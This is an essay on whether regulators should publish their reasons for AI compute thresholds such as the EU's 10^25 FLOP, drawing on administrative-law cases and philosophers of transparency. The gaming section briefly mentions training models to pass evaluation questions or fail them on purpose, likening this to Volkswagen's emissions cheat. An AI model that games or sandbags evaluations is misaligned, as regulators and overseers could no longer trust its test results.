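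Nobody knew how many lizards there were. Biologists used to estimate the population by counting droppings, until everyone agreed that this didn't work. A newer method was to catch lizards, mark them, release them and see how many marked ones were caught again. Only one such study was available, and its author warned that the data were sparse.

In 2006 the secretary found that lizards survived across most of their range. An appeals court rejected this finding in 2009 because a lack of evidence that the lizards were declining was not evidence that they were surviving. Vermeule answers that the opposite finding would have had no better support. He sides with the dissenting judge, John Noonan, who called the matter "anybody's guess" and would have deferred to "the government umpire". The law required the challengers to show that the finding was arbitrary, so Vermeule thinks the government should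 win when the evidence favors neither side.

I find this example less convincing than the general argument would need, because an official can lack facts without lacking reasons.

Gersen and Vermeule observe that the two mistakes are unequal. Failing to list a species that needs protection can end in extinction, while listing one needlessly costs money and can be corrected later. That is a first-order reason to list the lizard, however many remain. Vermeule would say, fairly, that the secretary may weigh the two mistakes differently, but the secretary can then state that judgement. Similarly, a body that can't tell how dangerous a 10^25 model will be can still say whether it would rather burden harmless models or miss dangerous ones.

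In the dispute over the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, both the facts and the method of assessment were uncertain. Using an army model of accidental releases, the Department of Energy estimated that pathogens were unlikely to escape and would do modest harm if they did. The opponents' experts objected that a model of accidents was unsuitable for assessing a deliberate attack. The court upheld the department in 2012, on the principle that an agency may rely on its own experts when experts disagree. Vermeule approves because he thinks nobody could have shown which model was right.

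### Three signs that reasons have run out

An official who says that reasons have run out may just have stopped looking for them. Vermeule gives judges three rough signs that reasons really have run out.

The first is that a critic could make the same complaint about either choice, as with the speed limits of 65 and 66. Vermeule's example concerns fixed indexed annuities, insurance contracts with returns linked to a stock index. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had to decide how securities law applied to them. In Vermeule's simplified version, the Commission believed that a decision either way would help competition by ending the legal uncertainty. A court objected that the opposite decision would also have ended the uncertainty, and this objection prolonged it.

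A choice between 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^25 easily passes this test, but a choice between 10^25 and 10^26 does not. In 2023, someone could have objected that a threshold of 10^26, unlike one of 10^25, would miss GPT-4, which the Commission wanted to cover.

Another sign is that experts can't resolve their disagreement. Vermeule concedes that this is only some evidence, because experts disagree for other reasons too. For example, researchers who argue over whether to use compute at all have plenty of first-order reasons but disagree about how good those reasons are.

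The last sign is that the agency says plainly that it has no reason to prefer its choice to the others. Vermeule thinks an agency that appears before the same judges year after year will hesitate to say this falsely, because being caught would damage its credibility. The negotiators who agreed on 10^25 made no such statement. They also had less credibility to lose, since people who negotiate a law may never have to defend it in court.

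### Picking and drawing lots

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in a 1977 paper. People choose when they decide for reasons and pick when they are indifferent between the options. Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a shopper facing a row of identical soup cans. The shopper has a reason to take a can but no reason to take any particular one, and she would go hungry if she waited for such a reason.

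Ullmann-Margalit explains in *Opting* that a choice is a case of picking when the reasons for each option are equally balanced, however much is at stake. If you had to escape through one of two doors and had no idea which was safe, you would have to pick.

A choice between 10^25 and 10^26 may be a little like the doors, since the difference could matter a great deal and the evidence is poor. A choice between 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^25 is more like the soup. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the gap is about 25 days' growth, and a legislature has no reason to prefer either number. But a developer whose model used 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP cares very much, because only the lower threshold would cover it. Unlike a shopper picking a can, a body that sets a threshold picks for other people and may favour some of them. Round numbers help a little, because a threshold of 1.07 × 10^25 would make people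 wonder whether it had been set to exempt a particular model just below it.

A lottery would remove the suspicion. In *Solomonic Judgements* (1989), the social theorist Jon Elster considered tossing a coin to settle custody disputes. A long court battle may hurt the child more than living with the slightly less suitable parent would, so a quick random decision could be better than a slow, accurate one. Elster thought people resist such lotteries partly because they dislike admitting that reason has limits.

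Vermeule would also let agencies toss coins. If the secretary has to guess about the lizards, a coin at least has no unconscious bias. American judges are hostile to the idea. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in 2011 that the Supreme Court would reverse "in an instant" a policy of tossing a coin to decide which deportable immigrants could apply for relief. Vermeule reads her as objecting to criteria unrelated to the purposes of immigration law, and he thinks an agency could still toss a coin once those purposes give it no further help in deciding.

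A body could publish the range it thinks defensible and pick the threshold from it at random, in public. Negotiators would probably refuse, because each side thinks its own figure is better than a random one. A random choice would also give up the convenience of matching thresholds elsewhere. Copying others is another method Vermeule discusses for deciding under uncertainty, though he warns that a common choice carries little information if everyone is copying.

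Randomness is also a poor reason to change a threshold. In a 2009 dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer imagined an official who had tossed a coin to decide which side of the road people should drive on. Breyer could accept the coin toss as an explanation for the original rule, but not for switching sides later. Developers plan around an existing threshold, so a body that moves it from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 should have a reason, even if it had none for choosing the original number.

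### Agreeing on a number without agreeing why

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorised agreements" for cases in which people accept the same outcome for different reasons. One person may want to protect endangered species because she thinks humans have duties to nature, and another because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. They can support the same law without settling their philosophical differences. Sunstein thinks such agreements help people who disagree deeply to live together, since nobody has to be told that her basic convictions are wrong.

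Suppose one government in a negotiation wants a threshold of 10^24 because it fears missing a dangerous model, another wants 10^26 because it fears burdening its companies, and they settle on 10^25. This differs from the lizard case because each government still has a first-order reason to prefer the number it wanted. But both also have a second-order reason to accept 10^25, since the law needs a number and without a compromise they might have no law.

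Sunstein's idea explains why such a deal may come without a common rationale, but it does little to justify saying nothing. He mainly defends silence about deep principles. People can leave those out and still give more modest reasons, such as that the threshold covers the largest models of the day. The two governments could also publish their opening positions and say that they compromised on 10^25, so the public would know that the figure was not a measurement.

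### Pretext, thin research and lost trust

An agency might claim uncertainty to hide a worse reason for its threshold, such as pleasing a company or avoiding the work of research. Vermeule accepts this danger but argues that it is not specific to claims of uncertainty, because agencies can lie about any decision. They can also lie by presenting a guess as a calculation.

Gersen and Vermeule add that a duty to give reasons often fails to expose pretexts. It works if an agency has bad reasons and can't disguise them, but not if the agency can think of a respectable justification. It may do harm if the agency has good reasons that rest on long experience and are hard to put into words. They suspect this last case is common, though they don't say how often it occurs.

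Vermeule relies on courts to expose pretexts through the usual methods, such as requiring a formal record, making agencies answer public comments and letting opponents question their experts. Those methods suit an American agency better than they suit the private talks that produced the 10^25 threshold. Without a transcript, nobody can check whether the negotiators had no further reason for choosing that number or had reasons they chose not to disclose.

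Notice & Comment's *Murphy on Vermeule on Rationally Arbitrary Decisionmaking (AdLaw Bridge Series)* raises a different worry, that agencies should not be the ones making arbitrary choices. An agency could gather the evidence, explain why it doesn't settle the matter, and let Congress make the arbitrary choice. The post acknowledges that a gridlocked Congress might never do so. The EU's legislature picked the original threshold itself but left later changes largely to the Commission.

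A body may also be uncertain only because it hasn't looked hard enough. Vermeule agrees that courts should send an agency back to do inexpensive research that would reduce its uncertainty. When the US National Park Service wanted to let more cruise ships into Glacier Bay in Alaska, its own records showed that inexpensive studies could clarify the likely effects on wildlife. He thinks the court was right to insist on a fuller assessment. But an agency has to stop researching at some point. He borrows the example of picking mushrooms in a large forest, where a walker who keeps looking for a better patch will go home with an empty basket. Nobody can calculate the best moment to stop without doing still more research.

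This excuse gets weaker with time. The negotiators of 2023 had few models near 10^25 to study and were trying to finish a deal. A body reviewing the threshold in 2026 has many more models to examine, as well as the Joint Research Centre's studies.

*Some Thoughts on Rational Decision-making*, a reply to Vermeule on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, argues that agencies should have to prove they are uncertain by explaining what they don't know and why more research wouldn't help. If they can't, a court should intervene. The post cites a 2013 Canadian judgment about a merger of landfill companies, though the Supreme Court of Canada later reversed the result. The judges wanted a precise figure where one was reasonably possible, and otherwise a rough estimate. The tribunal could use its discretion only where neither was possible, and it still had to make its reasoning clear.

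Admitting that an exact number was chosen without a reason may have drawbacks, however. Reviewing Vermeule's article for Jotwell, Richard Murphy wondered whether the small lies that officials tell when they have no more reasons to give have benefits that the truth might destroy. He gave no evidence either way. People might well obey a threshold less readily after hearing that its exact value was chosen without a reason. But they might also lose trust if a body claimed to have calculated 10^25 and someone then showed that the same method gave 3 × 10^25. Notice & Comment holds that Vermeule's case is stronger if the agency openly explains why it is uncertain and how it decided.

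### What the body still has to explain

Vermeule's argument is about what courts may demand, which leaves open whether a body owes the public reasons. He expects the public and policymakers to judge over time whether an agency has been too optimistic or too pessimistic. They can hardly do so without knowing what the agency assumed. Gersen and Vermeule also recognise the view that publishing reasons is valuable because it helps people outside the courts oversee an agency and encourages officials to think before they act. They don't refute this view, and argue only that explanations have drawbacks too.

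The argument also does not excuse a body that had no reasons at all. Gersen and Vermeule still require agencies to act on reasons, even if only second-order ones. A body that says "we had to draw a line, and the evidence did not favour any figure in this range" has given such a reason, and has published it if the statement is public.

The argument also covers only the choice of a number within the range. Vermeule says that it takes expertise to reach the point where reasons run out, so a body that claims to have reached it should be able to describe how it got there. It should be able to explain why it based the threshold on compute and what would go wrong at 10^23 or 10^27, even though the range will have no exact limits.

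A body that sets a threshold should also explain when it will review it. Vermeule notes that waiting for better information is more valuable when a decision is hard to reverse. The Commission can change its threshold without a new law, so uncertainty was a decent reason for the EU to settle on a number quickly in 2023, but it is a poor reason to keep that number indefinitely.

A body could explain its threshold in a short paragraph. It might write that it used compute because developers can estimate it before training, that a much lower threshold would have caught models already known to be harmless, and that a much higher one would have missed the most capable models at the time. It could add that it chose 10^25 from the figures in between because it is a round number, and that it would review the choice in a year.

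## The view that experts should not have to publish their reasons

Experts can write a paragraph explaining their reasons in an afternoon, so the effort doesn't justify withholding it. Opponents of a duty to publish usually object to publicity itself. They worry that it makes experts dishonest or timid, limits their discretion, helps companies evade the rules, or helps criminals. Most would still let a reviewer read the reasons in private.

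### Reasons that outsiders cannot follow

In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill attacked the idea that openness makes people more trustworthy. She thought that people who expect everything they write to become public "may massage the truth". For instance, employers write bland references and officials play down whatever is awkward. The public then has less reason to believe the extra documents that openness produces.

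O'Neill worried that experts would act as before and just make their paperwork look better. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2021), thinks having to publish their reasons can also change what they do. Experts often act on reasons that take years of training to appreciate. If they must justify themselves to people who lack both the training and the time, they will look for reasons those people can follow. Some will act on their real reasons and invent others for the public, as O'Neill feared. Others will avoid anything they can't defend to outsiders, though they may still use their own judgement to choose among the remaining options. In the worst case, experts will adopt the outsiders' reasons as their own.

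Nguyen gives the example of the National Endowment for the Arts, which hands out US government grants. Early on, it was accused of favouritism, and its critics in Congress pointed to the poor ticket sales of plays it had funded. The endowment might have backed a play because it was daring, but most people can check ticket sales more easily than they can tell a sincere artistic judgement from a favour to an old friend. If the endowment only wanted to protect itself, it would pick the best plays from those likely to sell reasonably well, but if it came to accept the criticism, it would look for the plays likely to sell the most tickets.

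Nguyen retells the historian Theodore Porter's account of a similar change at the US Army Corps of Engineers. For more than a hundred years, its engineers weighed many different considerations in words, without cost-benefit analysis. They adopted the method because members of Congress kept accusing them of choosing projects as political favours. Outsiders could check the calculations more easily, but the calculations tended to leave out anything without a price.

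Like ticket sales, training compute is easy for anyone to understand and for an auditor to check, but Heim and Koessler call it a very crude proxy for risk. Suppose a panel of testers has learned, over months of working with frontier models, to recognise the worrying ones, but can't reduce that judgement to a score. If the testers must defend their threshold to the public, they may settle for a compute threshold instead. Regulators have another reason to use compute, though. Developers need to know before training whether the rules will apply, and testers can't tell them that until there is a model to test.

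Nguyen's argument is more convincing for doctors than for threshold-setting bodies. One of his examples of skill that defies explanation is a paediatrician who sees at a glance that a baby is ill, but nobody can recognise 10^25 as the right threshold that way. Testers may well have a trained sense of which models are dangerous, but they can say that they relied on it. A panel could write that six of its nine testers judged a model dangerous despite its modest scores, and that it gave their judgement more weight than the scores. Outsiders couldn't check the judgement, but they would know that the threshold was based on it, and they could ask who the testers were and how accurate their earlier judgements had been.

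Nguyen also makes an exception that covers much of what these bodies do. He discusses COMPAS, software that American courts use in sentencing to predict whether an offender will commit more crimes. Developers of such software must decide whether to use data on people's social and economic position. The data make the predictions more accurate but are also likely to lead to longer sentences for poorer people. Experts in machine learning know how to build either version, but they aren't experts in fairness, so Nguyen thinks the case for public scrutiny is unusually strong. A panel also makes a choice outside its expertise when it decides how many harmless models to burden for each dangerous one it catches.

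The argument gives legislatures little excuse to withhold their reasons either, because Nguyen is concerned with specialists, not politicians, who act as proxies for the voters. Even for specialists, he recommends occasional public checks rather than constant publicity. He compares publicity to a leash, which should be "a long and loose one". A panel that published its reasons when it set a threshold, and again at each yearly review, would be on a fairly long leash, unlike one that had to broadcast its meetings.

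O'Neill's later work supports the same conclusion. About ten years after the lectures, in *Trustworthiness Before Trust*, she still thought that transparency could do more harm than good, but she regarded communication that people can easily assess as "important and often indispensable". A thousand pages of minutes might make a panel transparent without helping anyone judge its work. A one-page statement of its decision, evidence and doubts would be more useful, and would give its members less published text to worry about.

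### Reasons as commitments

In "Giving Reasons" (1995), the American legal theorist Frederick Schauer pointed out that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports, so giving one creates a commitment about other cases. This is a difficulty even if experts are honest and the public understands them perfectly. If a mother tells her son that he can't go to a party because it is a school night, she implies that he can't go to parties on other school nights either. If she only says no, she can say yes next Tuesday without contradicting herself. Once she has given the reason, she can still make an exception, but she will have to explain it.

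Schauer thought this helped to explain why lawyers, who talk so much about reasons, often give none. American juries normally return a verdict without explaining it, and when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case, it usually doesn't say why. Because it hasn't committed itself to an answer, the Court can take up the same question a year later, when it knows more.

A threshold applies to every model that meets its description. The reason behind it is more general, because it also bears on every threshold the body might set in future. This matters a great deal when a threshold will soon need revising. For example, someone could have given at least two reasons for setting the threshold at 10^25 in 2023.

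The first is that the law should cover the most advanced models of the day. In that case the threshold has to rise as those models grow. If their training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, it grows 64-fold in three years:

10^25 × 4^3 = 6.4 × 10^26

The other reason is that any model as capable as GPT-4 might be dangerous. In that case the threshold has to fall, because better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed for that capability shrinks to a third each year, the result after three years is:

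10^25 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23

Both reasons fitted the original number equally well, but after three years they lead to thresholds about 1,700 times apart. A legislature that published either one would have committed itself to a direction before it knew which made sense. It might have discovered, for example, that models like GPT-4 were fairly harmless, or that a new training method had made compute a useless guide. Schauer's argument is therefore strongest when a body knows little and expects to learn a lot, which describes the EU's position in 2023 quite well.

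But in the same example, silence also makes it harder for a developer planning a large training run to predict whether the threshold will move up or down. And a body that has never chosen between the two reasons can use whichever suits the company or government pressing it at the time. Schauer himself accepted that a duty to give reasons can be worthwhile where decision-makers are prone to bias, self-interest or haste. That may describe the EU's negotiators, who were working to finish a deal on one of the most heavily lobbied parts of the Act.

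A body can also limit its commitment by saying that its reason holds for a year, or until tests show that models just above the threshold are harmless. It can change its policy, too. The 2009 case in which Justice Breyer wrote about the coin toss concerned the American broadcasting regulator, which had started to punish stations for single swear words that it used to tolerate. The Supreme Court's majority held that an agency must acknowledge a change of policy and have good reasons for the new one, but needn't prove that the new policy is better than the old. The agency has to explain more if people have relied on the old policy or if it now contradicts its earlier findings. These requirements seem a small burden for a body that sets thresholds.

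In the EU, the commitment has been too weak rather than too strong. Recital 111 comes close to giving the first of the two reasons, but the threshold has stayed at 10^25 as the largest models have grown.

### Gaming the threshold

A developer that knows where a threshold lies can try to stay just below it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes several ways to make a model more capable without a matching increase in the compute counted under the law, such as building on an existing model or letting the finished model do more computing each time it answers a question. The paper quotes the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who wrote that the EU threshold encourages developers "to optimize models to fall under the threshold" without necessarily making the models safer.

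Someone who wants to keep the reasons secret can go further and argue that publishing them helps developers avoid the rules. If a body announces that it chose compute as a stand-in for capability, developers learn that they can gain capability by other means without triggering the rules. If it adds that it chose 10^25 to cover one particular kind of model, they can look for a kind it overlooked.

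Publishing the threshold causes nearly all the harm that this argument attributes to publishing the reasons, and a body can't keep the threshold secret. A developer has to know the threshold, and how to count towards it, before it can obey the law. Once it knows both, it can work out what isn't counted. Large developers employ people who understand the link between compute and capability at least as well as the regulator does, so they would learn little from an official explanation. Withholding it would mostly keep outsiders from learning the reasons.

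Published reasons can even make gaming harder. If the public record shows that the threshold exists to catch highly capable models, a developer that keeps such a model just under the threshold, at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, can't plausibly claim that the law was never meant for it. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and a stated purpose would help it defend the designation in court. Pistillo and Villalobos want lawmakers to take account of compute that the current rules may leave out, which also involves openness because developers would have to be able to read the new counting rules.

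The risk of gaming is a better reason for secrecy when the threshold is a test result. A developer that has the questions in advance can train a model to do well on them, or to fail them on purpose. Volkswagen did something similar with software that recognised the conditions of the official emissions test, turned the car's pollution controls fully on, and eased them off on the road. To do this, the company needed to know the testing procedure, but knowing why regulators had chosen the emissions limit would not have helped it.

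American tax law separates the two kinds of information in a similar way. The tax authority publishes the rules that determine what people owe, but it can keep secret the standards it uses to pick returns for audit. A body with an evaluation threshold could likewise keep its test questions and schedule secret and still publish which abilities it tests for, what score counts as dangerous, and why.

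### Test results that are unsafe to publish

The security argument is the hardest to answer, because publishing the evidence can do harm. If testers study whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, their full results would show which steps the model gets right and where it goes wrong. A criminal could use those results to decide when to trust the model. A panel that bases its threshold on them can't safely publish everything that persuaded it.

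Biologists have faced this problem. By 2011 two research groups had altered bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the methods, but officials struggled to find a workable way to give the missing details only to the researchers who needed them. A few months later the board reviewed revised versions and recommended publishing both papers, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. In the split vote, members who had read the same paper disagreed about whether it was safe to publish.

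For compute thresholds, however, there is rarely much to hide. Recital 111 and the Commission's answer about GPT-4 wouldn't help a terrorist, nor would a proper explanation of why the EU chose 10^25 over 10^26. Even a panel that relied on dangerous tests could report that the smaller models gave amateurs no measurable help and some of the larger ones did. It would have to leave out the questions and the models' answers, but those are evidence for the reason, not the reason itself. The evidence and the reason are harder to separate when an evaluation threshold mentions a particular step in making a weapon, because the threshold may reveal which step the experts fear most.

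It also matters who decides what is too dangerous to publish. In 1948 an American bomber crashed in Georgia during a test of secret equipment. The widows of three civilians killed in the crash sued and asked for the accident report. The air force refused on grounds of national security, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. When people saw it decades later, it contained little about the secret equipment and much about poor maintenance. The air force may have been sincere, but nobody outside it had checked. A body that has set a threshold badly has the same temptation to call its file sensitive, and so does a company with embarrassing test results.

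### A reviewer with clearance

One answer is to let an independent reviewer with a security clearance read the whole file. The reviewer could check whether the dangerous test results support the public statement and report the finding. The reviewer could also object if the body had marked something secret merely because it was awkward.

This also suits Nguyen's argument, since he thinks scrutiny does the least harm when experts do it. Another tester can understand a judgement that would mean nothing to a newspaper reader. But he warns that expert oversight only moves the problem, because the public now has to decide whether to trust the reviewer. The closer the reviewer is to the people under review, the less reason the public has to trust them. There are only a few frontier companies, so many qualified reviewers may have worked for one of them or hope to.

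Some experts can be judged by their results. Nguyen points out that anyone can recognise a good bridge-builder, because the bridges don't fall down. A threshold can't be judged this way, because if ten years pass without a catastrophe, it may have been well placed, far too strict, or irrelevant to the danger. The public can't judge the reviewer by results either, so a bare assurance that all is well gives them little reason for confidence. It would help if the reviewer had to publish a short finding and had the power to say that the body's reasons were inadequate.

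### A public summary and a confidential annex

The body could also disclose part of its explanation and keep the rest confidential. The EU's Court of Justice decided how far a body can do this in the 2021 Landesbank Baden-Württemberg case, which concerned a German bank's contribution to the Single Resolution Board's common fund. A bank pays more if it looks riskier than the others, so the board needs confidential figures from all of them to calculate one bank's contribution.

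The General Court, which heard the case first, thought the board should have given the bank enough information to verify its bill. The Court of Justice found this too strict. According to the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, an EU body that demands money from a company doesn't always have to supply every figure behind the sum, and it must generally keep competitors' business secrets confidential. But the judges ruled that the board still had to give reasons, which meant disclosing its method and enough information for the bank to understand roughly how the board had assessed it relative to other banks.

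The board's method also uses thresholds. It sorts banks into groups, called bins, by various measures of risk, and the sorting affects what each bank pays. The Court held that the board could reveal the values at which each bin starts and stops without giving away anyone's secrets. The board lost because it did not give those values in its decision or on its website, and so had told the bank less than it safely could have.

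With the limits of the bins and some anonymous totals, a bank can check that the board used the data it sent in. It can also spot figures that look implausible to anyone who knows the industry, and decide whether to sue. It can't find every mistake this way, as the Court admitted, but judges can ask for the confidential data without making them public. FRA's *CJEU Joined Cases C-584/20 P and C-621/20 P / Judgment* (2021), a summary by the EU's fundamental-rights agency, shows that the Court borrowed this idea from the case of Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose money the EU had frozen on suspicion of links to terrorism. The ruling therefore combines a public method with confidential data that judges can inspect.

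After its defeat, the Single Resolution Board welcomed the "legal clarity and guidance" in its *SRB statement on European Court of Justice judgment*. But banks kept winning such cases. Agence Europe's *General Court of EU annuls three decisions on bank contributions* (2024) reports that two Austrian banks and a French one overturned their bills for 2021 because the board had again given inadequate reasons.

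Another of these rulings bears on O'Neill's fear that experts will invent reasons for the public. According to Mondaq's *CJEU Annuls Resolution Board's Decision Due To Lack Of Transparency*, the court found that the Resolution Board had described one method of calculation and used another, and insisted that the people concerned must be able to find out the real reason for a decision. A duty to publish may tempt experts to invent reasons, but it also lets a court compare the method they published with the one they used, which the court could not have done here if the board had said nothing.

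A body with an evaluation threshold could follow the Landesbank model fairly closely. It would publish the danger it was concerned about, the kind of test it used, the score that triggers the duties, and how many of the models it tested scored on each side of it. The questions, the answers and the names of the models would go in an annex for the reviewer.

The comparison is imperfect in ways that favour secrecy. The ruling protected a bank that had to pay a specific sum, while a threshold is a general rule, for which EU courts expect less detailed reasons. The ruling also dealt with commercial secrets, and leaking those causes financial losses rather than deaths. Publishing anonymous aggregate figures is riskier in AI, too. The resolution fund covers thousands of banks, so an average reveals almost nothing about any one of them. If a body published the average score of models from only two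 companies, each company could use its own score to work out the other's exactly.

None of this requires a body to publish its internal arguments. The European Central Bank's rules on access to documents make an exception for the confidential proceedings of its decision-making bodies, which came up in the General Court's *Aeris Invest v ECB* (2021), a dispute over papers about the failed Spanish bank Banco Popular. Members of a panel could likewise disagree, change their minds and say foolish things in private, and still owe the public a statement of what they concluded and why. That would meet much of Nguyen's concern about experts who feel constantly watched.

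### Publishing later

The remaining option is to publish everything after a delay. The US Federal Reserve releases transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years, and software researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a security hole before they describe it publicly. The delay works in software because the hole is no longer dangerous once the company has fixed it and customers have installed the update.

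Some AI test results would likewise become safer to publish over time. If a company adds safeguards that stop a model from giving a certain kind of help, a report that it once gave that help becomes much less useful to criminals. But if the developer has released the model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies, and the report stays dangerous for as long as people can run the model. A body would have to choose the delay case by case, and sometimes it would be unable to set a safe publication date.

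Reasons for a threshold also lose their value if they are published too late. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the largest runs grow about a thousandfold in five years, and an explanation of the old threshold would by then be mostly of historical interest. People need to see the reasons in time to argue about the next threshold. The Commission's consultation on its guidelines didn't allow this, because the Joint Research Centre's studies came out afterwards. A body that has to withhold something could promise to release it, with any redactions still needed, a month before it consults the public on a revision.

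## Whether an exact number can be justified

Publishing reasons before a consultation helps only if the reasons bear on the number under discussion. American courts have long dealt with this problem because companies often sue regulators over numerical limits. None of the agencies could show that its figure was the best possible, but judges upheld some figures and rejected others, depending mostly on how well the agency had connected the figure to its purpose.

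### Numbers that reasoning cannot reach

Patrick Hoctor kept lions, tigers and other big cats on a farm in Indiana. In 1982 a vet from the US Department of Agriculture suggested a six-foot fence around the compound, and Hoctor built one. The next year the department told its inspectors in an internal memo that dangerous animals needed an outer fence at least eight feet high, and from 1990 it cited Hoctor because his fence was two feet too low. The department wanted the fence to stop escaped cats and keep out predators, though Judge Richard Posner doubted that big cats in Indiana needed protection from predators.

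In *Hoctor v. United States Department of Agriculture* (1996), the department claimed that its eight-foot minimum for fences merely interpreted a published regulation, which required only that housing be strong enough to contain the animals. Judge Posner of the Seventh Circuit rejected this claim because there was "no way to reason to" eight feet rather than seven and a half, nine or ten.

He didn't think this made the number unlawful in itself. The number was arbitrary in the sense that a different one would have served the purpose about as well, which is close to Vermeule's idea of a decision without a first-order reason. But the choice still mattered to animal dealers, some of whom might have to replace their fences with higher ones. The department therefore had to propose the number in public, hear comments and offer some justification, though a looser one than judges would give for a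 rule of their own. It had done none of this, so Hoctor won.

Posner mentioned two ways to make an exact number easier to defend. An agency can take it from an established technical standard, as the mine safety agency did when it used doctors' numerical scale for reading X-rays of black-lung disease. Or it can treat the number as a presumption. If the department had presumed that any fence under eight feet was unsafe but let dealers prove otherwise, Hoctor could have tried to show that a lower fence with a moat was safe. The AI Act's 10^25 threshold is a presumption of this kind.

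Gersen (2007), in *Legislative Rules Revisited*, found Posner's approach novel but unsatisfying, and would scrap much of the law that determines which rules need the full procedure. He noted that the court could have let the memo stand as a statement of the department's intentions. The department would then have had to prove that Hoctor's particular fence was unsound, not just measure it. The Commission's 10^23 figure for general-purpose models has a similar status, because it appears in guidelines that don't bind the courts.

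The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, also accepts that exact numbers are partly arbitrary. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had barred cable companies from filling more than 40 percent of their channels with programmes from their own affiliates. In *Time Warner Entertainment Co., L.P. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2001), the court said that nobody could expect the FCC to show why 40 percent was materially better than 39 or 41. It still sent the limit back to the FCC, which hadn't explained why 50 percent was too high or 30 too low. The FCC had said only that 40 percent was an appropriate balance, and the court thought the agency had apparently plucked the figure "out of thin air".

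### Evidence and objections

An agency may have good evidence for its number and still lose in court if it does not disclose that evidence. In 1970 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set minimum temperatures for smoking fish, to kill the spores that cause botulism, a rare and often deadly form of food poisoning. Processors had to heat every fish to 180°F for at least 30 minutes if its moisture contained 3.5 percent salt, or to 150°F for the same time if it contained 5 percent. The FDA called these the safest known methods but admitted that nobody had worked out adequate figures for each species.

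Nova Scotia Food Products, which smoked whitefish, told the FDA that so much heat would destroy some kinds of fish as a product. The government's own fisheries bureau suggested separate figures for each species, and lower temperatures combined with salt and nitrite. The FDA dismissed the first suggestion in general terms and did not answer the second or the company's complaint. The history of the disease partly supported the company. Between 1899 and 1964, investigators had traced eight cases of botulism to smoked whitefish, all from vacuum packs, which the industry then abandoned. From 1964 to 1970 the industry processed another 17.25 million pounds without a reported case.

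The company didn't learn which studies the FDA had used until the government took it to court. It then objected that the researchers had injected ground fish with millions of spores, far more than occur in nature. By then it was too late to bring new scientific evidence. Open Casebook's *Informal Rulemaking and Informal Adjudication* reproduces the 1977 appeal judgment, in which Judge Murray Gurfein held the regulation invalid for whitefish sold without vacuum packing. He reasoned that people can't usefully comment on a scientific paper unless they can read it.

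Gurfein didn't ask why the FDA had chosen 180 degrees over 175. He would even have let the agency ruin the whitefish trade if it had openly decided that public health required doing so. When the facts didn't settle a question, he expected an agency to say so and to name the considerations that persuaded it. He saw no good reason to hide the research except to protect trade secrets or national security.

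One compute threshold for every kind of AI model is open to the same objection as one temperature for every kind of fish, which is that the right number may differ from kind to kind. President Biden's order set a separate, much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. A body that uses a single threshold should explain why it suits such different models.

The Supreme Court set out the general American standard in *State Farm* (1983), a case that did not involve a numerical cut-off. The government had withdrawn a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars, and the Court found that it had neglected an alternative to withdrawal and relied on a finding that conflicted with the evidence. Under the test, as quoted in Pierce's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection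 between the facts found and the choice made". An agency normally fails the test if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or offers an explanation too implausible to be attributed to expertise or a difference of opinion.

Pierce notes that the Court still relied on these duties in 2024 and 2025, but he worries that the Court may weaken them because they go well beyond the text of the Administrative Procedure Act. In 1935 the Court upheld a rule after the agency's lawyer merely suggested a plausible justification for it. If judges returned to that approach, a lawyer could defend almost any compute threshold with a reason that nobody had considered when choosing it.

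EU courts have addressed the related question of what an institution must say when it rejects its own experts' advice. In 1998 the Council banned farmers from adding the antibiotic virginiamycin to animal feed as a growth promoter. It feared that bacteria would become resistant and spread to people, although the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, where the concern had arisen. The manufacturer sued, and in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) the Court of First Instance upheld the ban.

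The court held that politicians may decide how much risk society should accept, and may act before scientists are certain, though not on a purely hypothetical danger. But an institution that departs from its experts' opinion must explain why, with reasoning at least as scientific as theirs. If the Commission raised the AI threshold against the Scientific Panel's advice, it could not answer the panel's evidence with a sentence about competitiveness. It could still accept that evidence and say it was willing to bear more risk.

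### From the evidence to the figure

The FCC's other cable limit in the Time Warner case had a much fuller explanation. It stopped any company from serving more than 30 percent of the country's pay-television subscribers, so that large companies couldn't shut a new channel out of the market. The FCC calculated the limit in three steps:

1. An average channel needs 15 million subscribers to survive. That was nearly 19 percent of the roughly 80 million in the market, which the FCC rounded up to 20.
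2. A channel reaches only about half the subscribers of the companies that agree to carry it, so it needs access to 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 40 percent of the market.
3. If the two largest companies both refuse the channel, and each has 30 percent, then 1 − (2 × 0.30) = 40 percent of the market remains.

The D.C. Circuit rejected the FCC's figure despite this reasoning, and the published reasons for 10^25 contain nothing like it. The court objected to the third step, which assumed that two companies would turn the channel down. The law let the FCC guard against refusal by one very large company or by several acting together, but the FCC had no evidence that companies were colluding or likely to collude. If only one company refuses, a limit of 60 percent leaves the same 40 percent of the market open, so the judges thought the record might support that limit, which is twice the FCC's figure.

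The cable limits restricted how many people a company could speak to and what it could show them, so the judges applied a stricter test, under the Constitution's protection of free speech, than they would apply to an ordinary product rule. But a calculation that looks precise can still be wrong by a factor of two because of one unsupported assumption.

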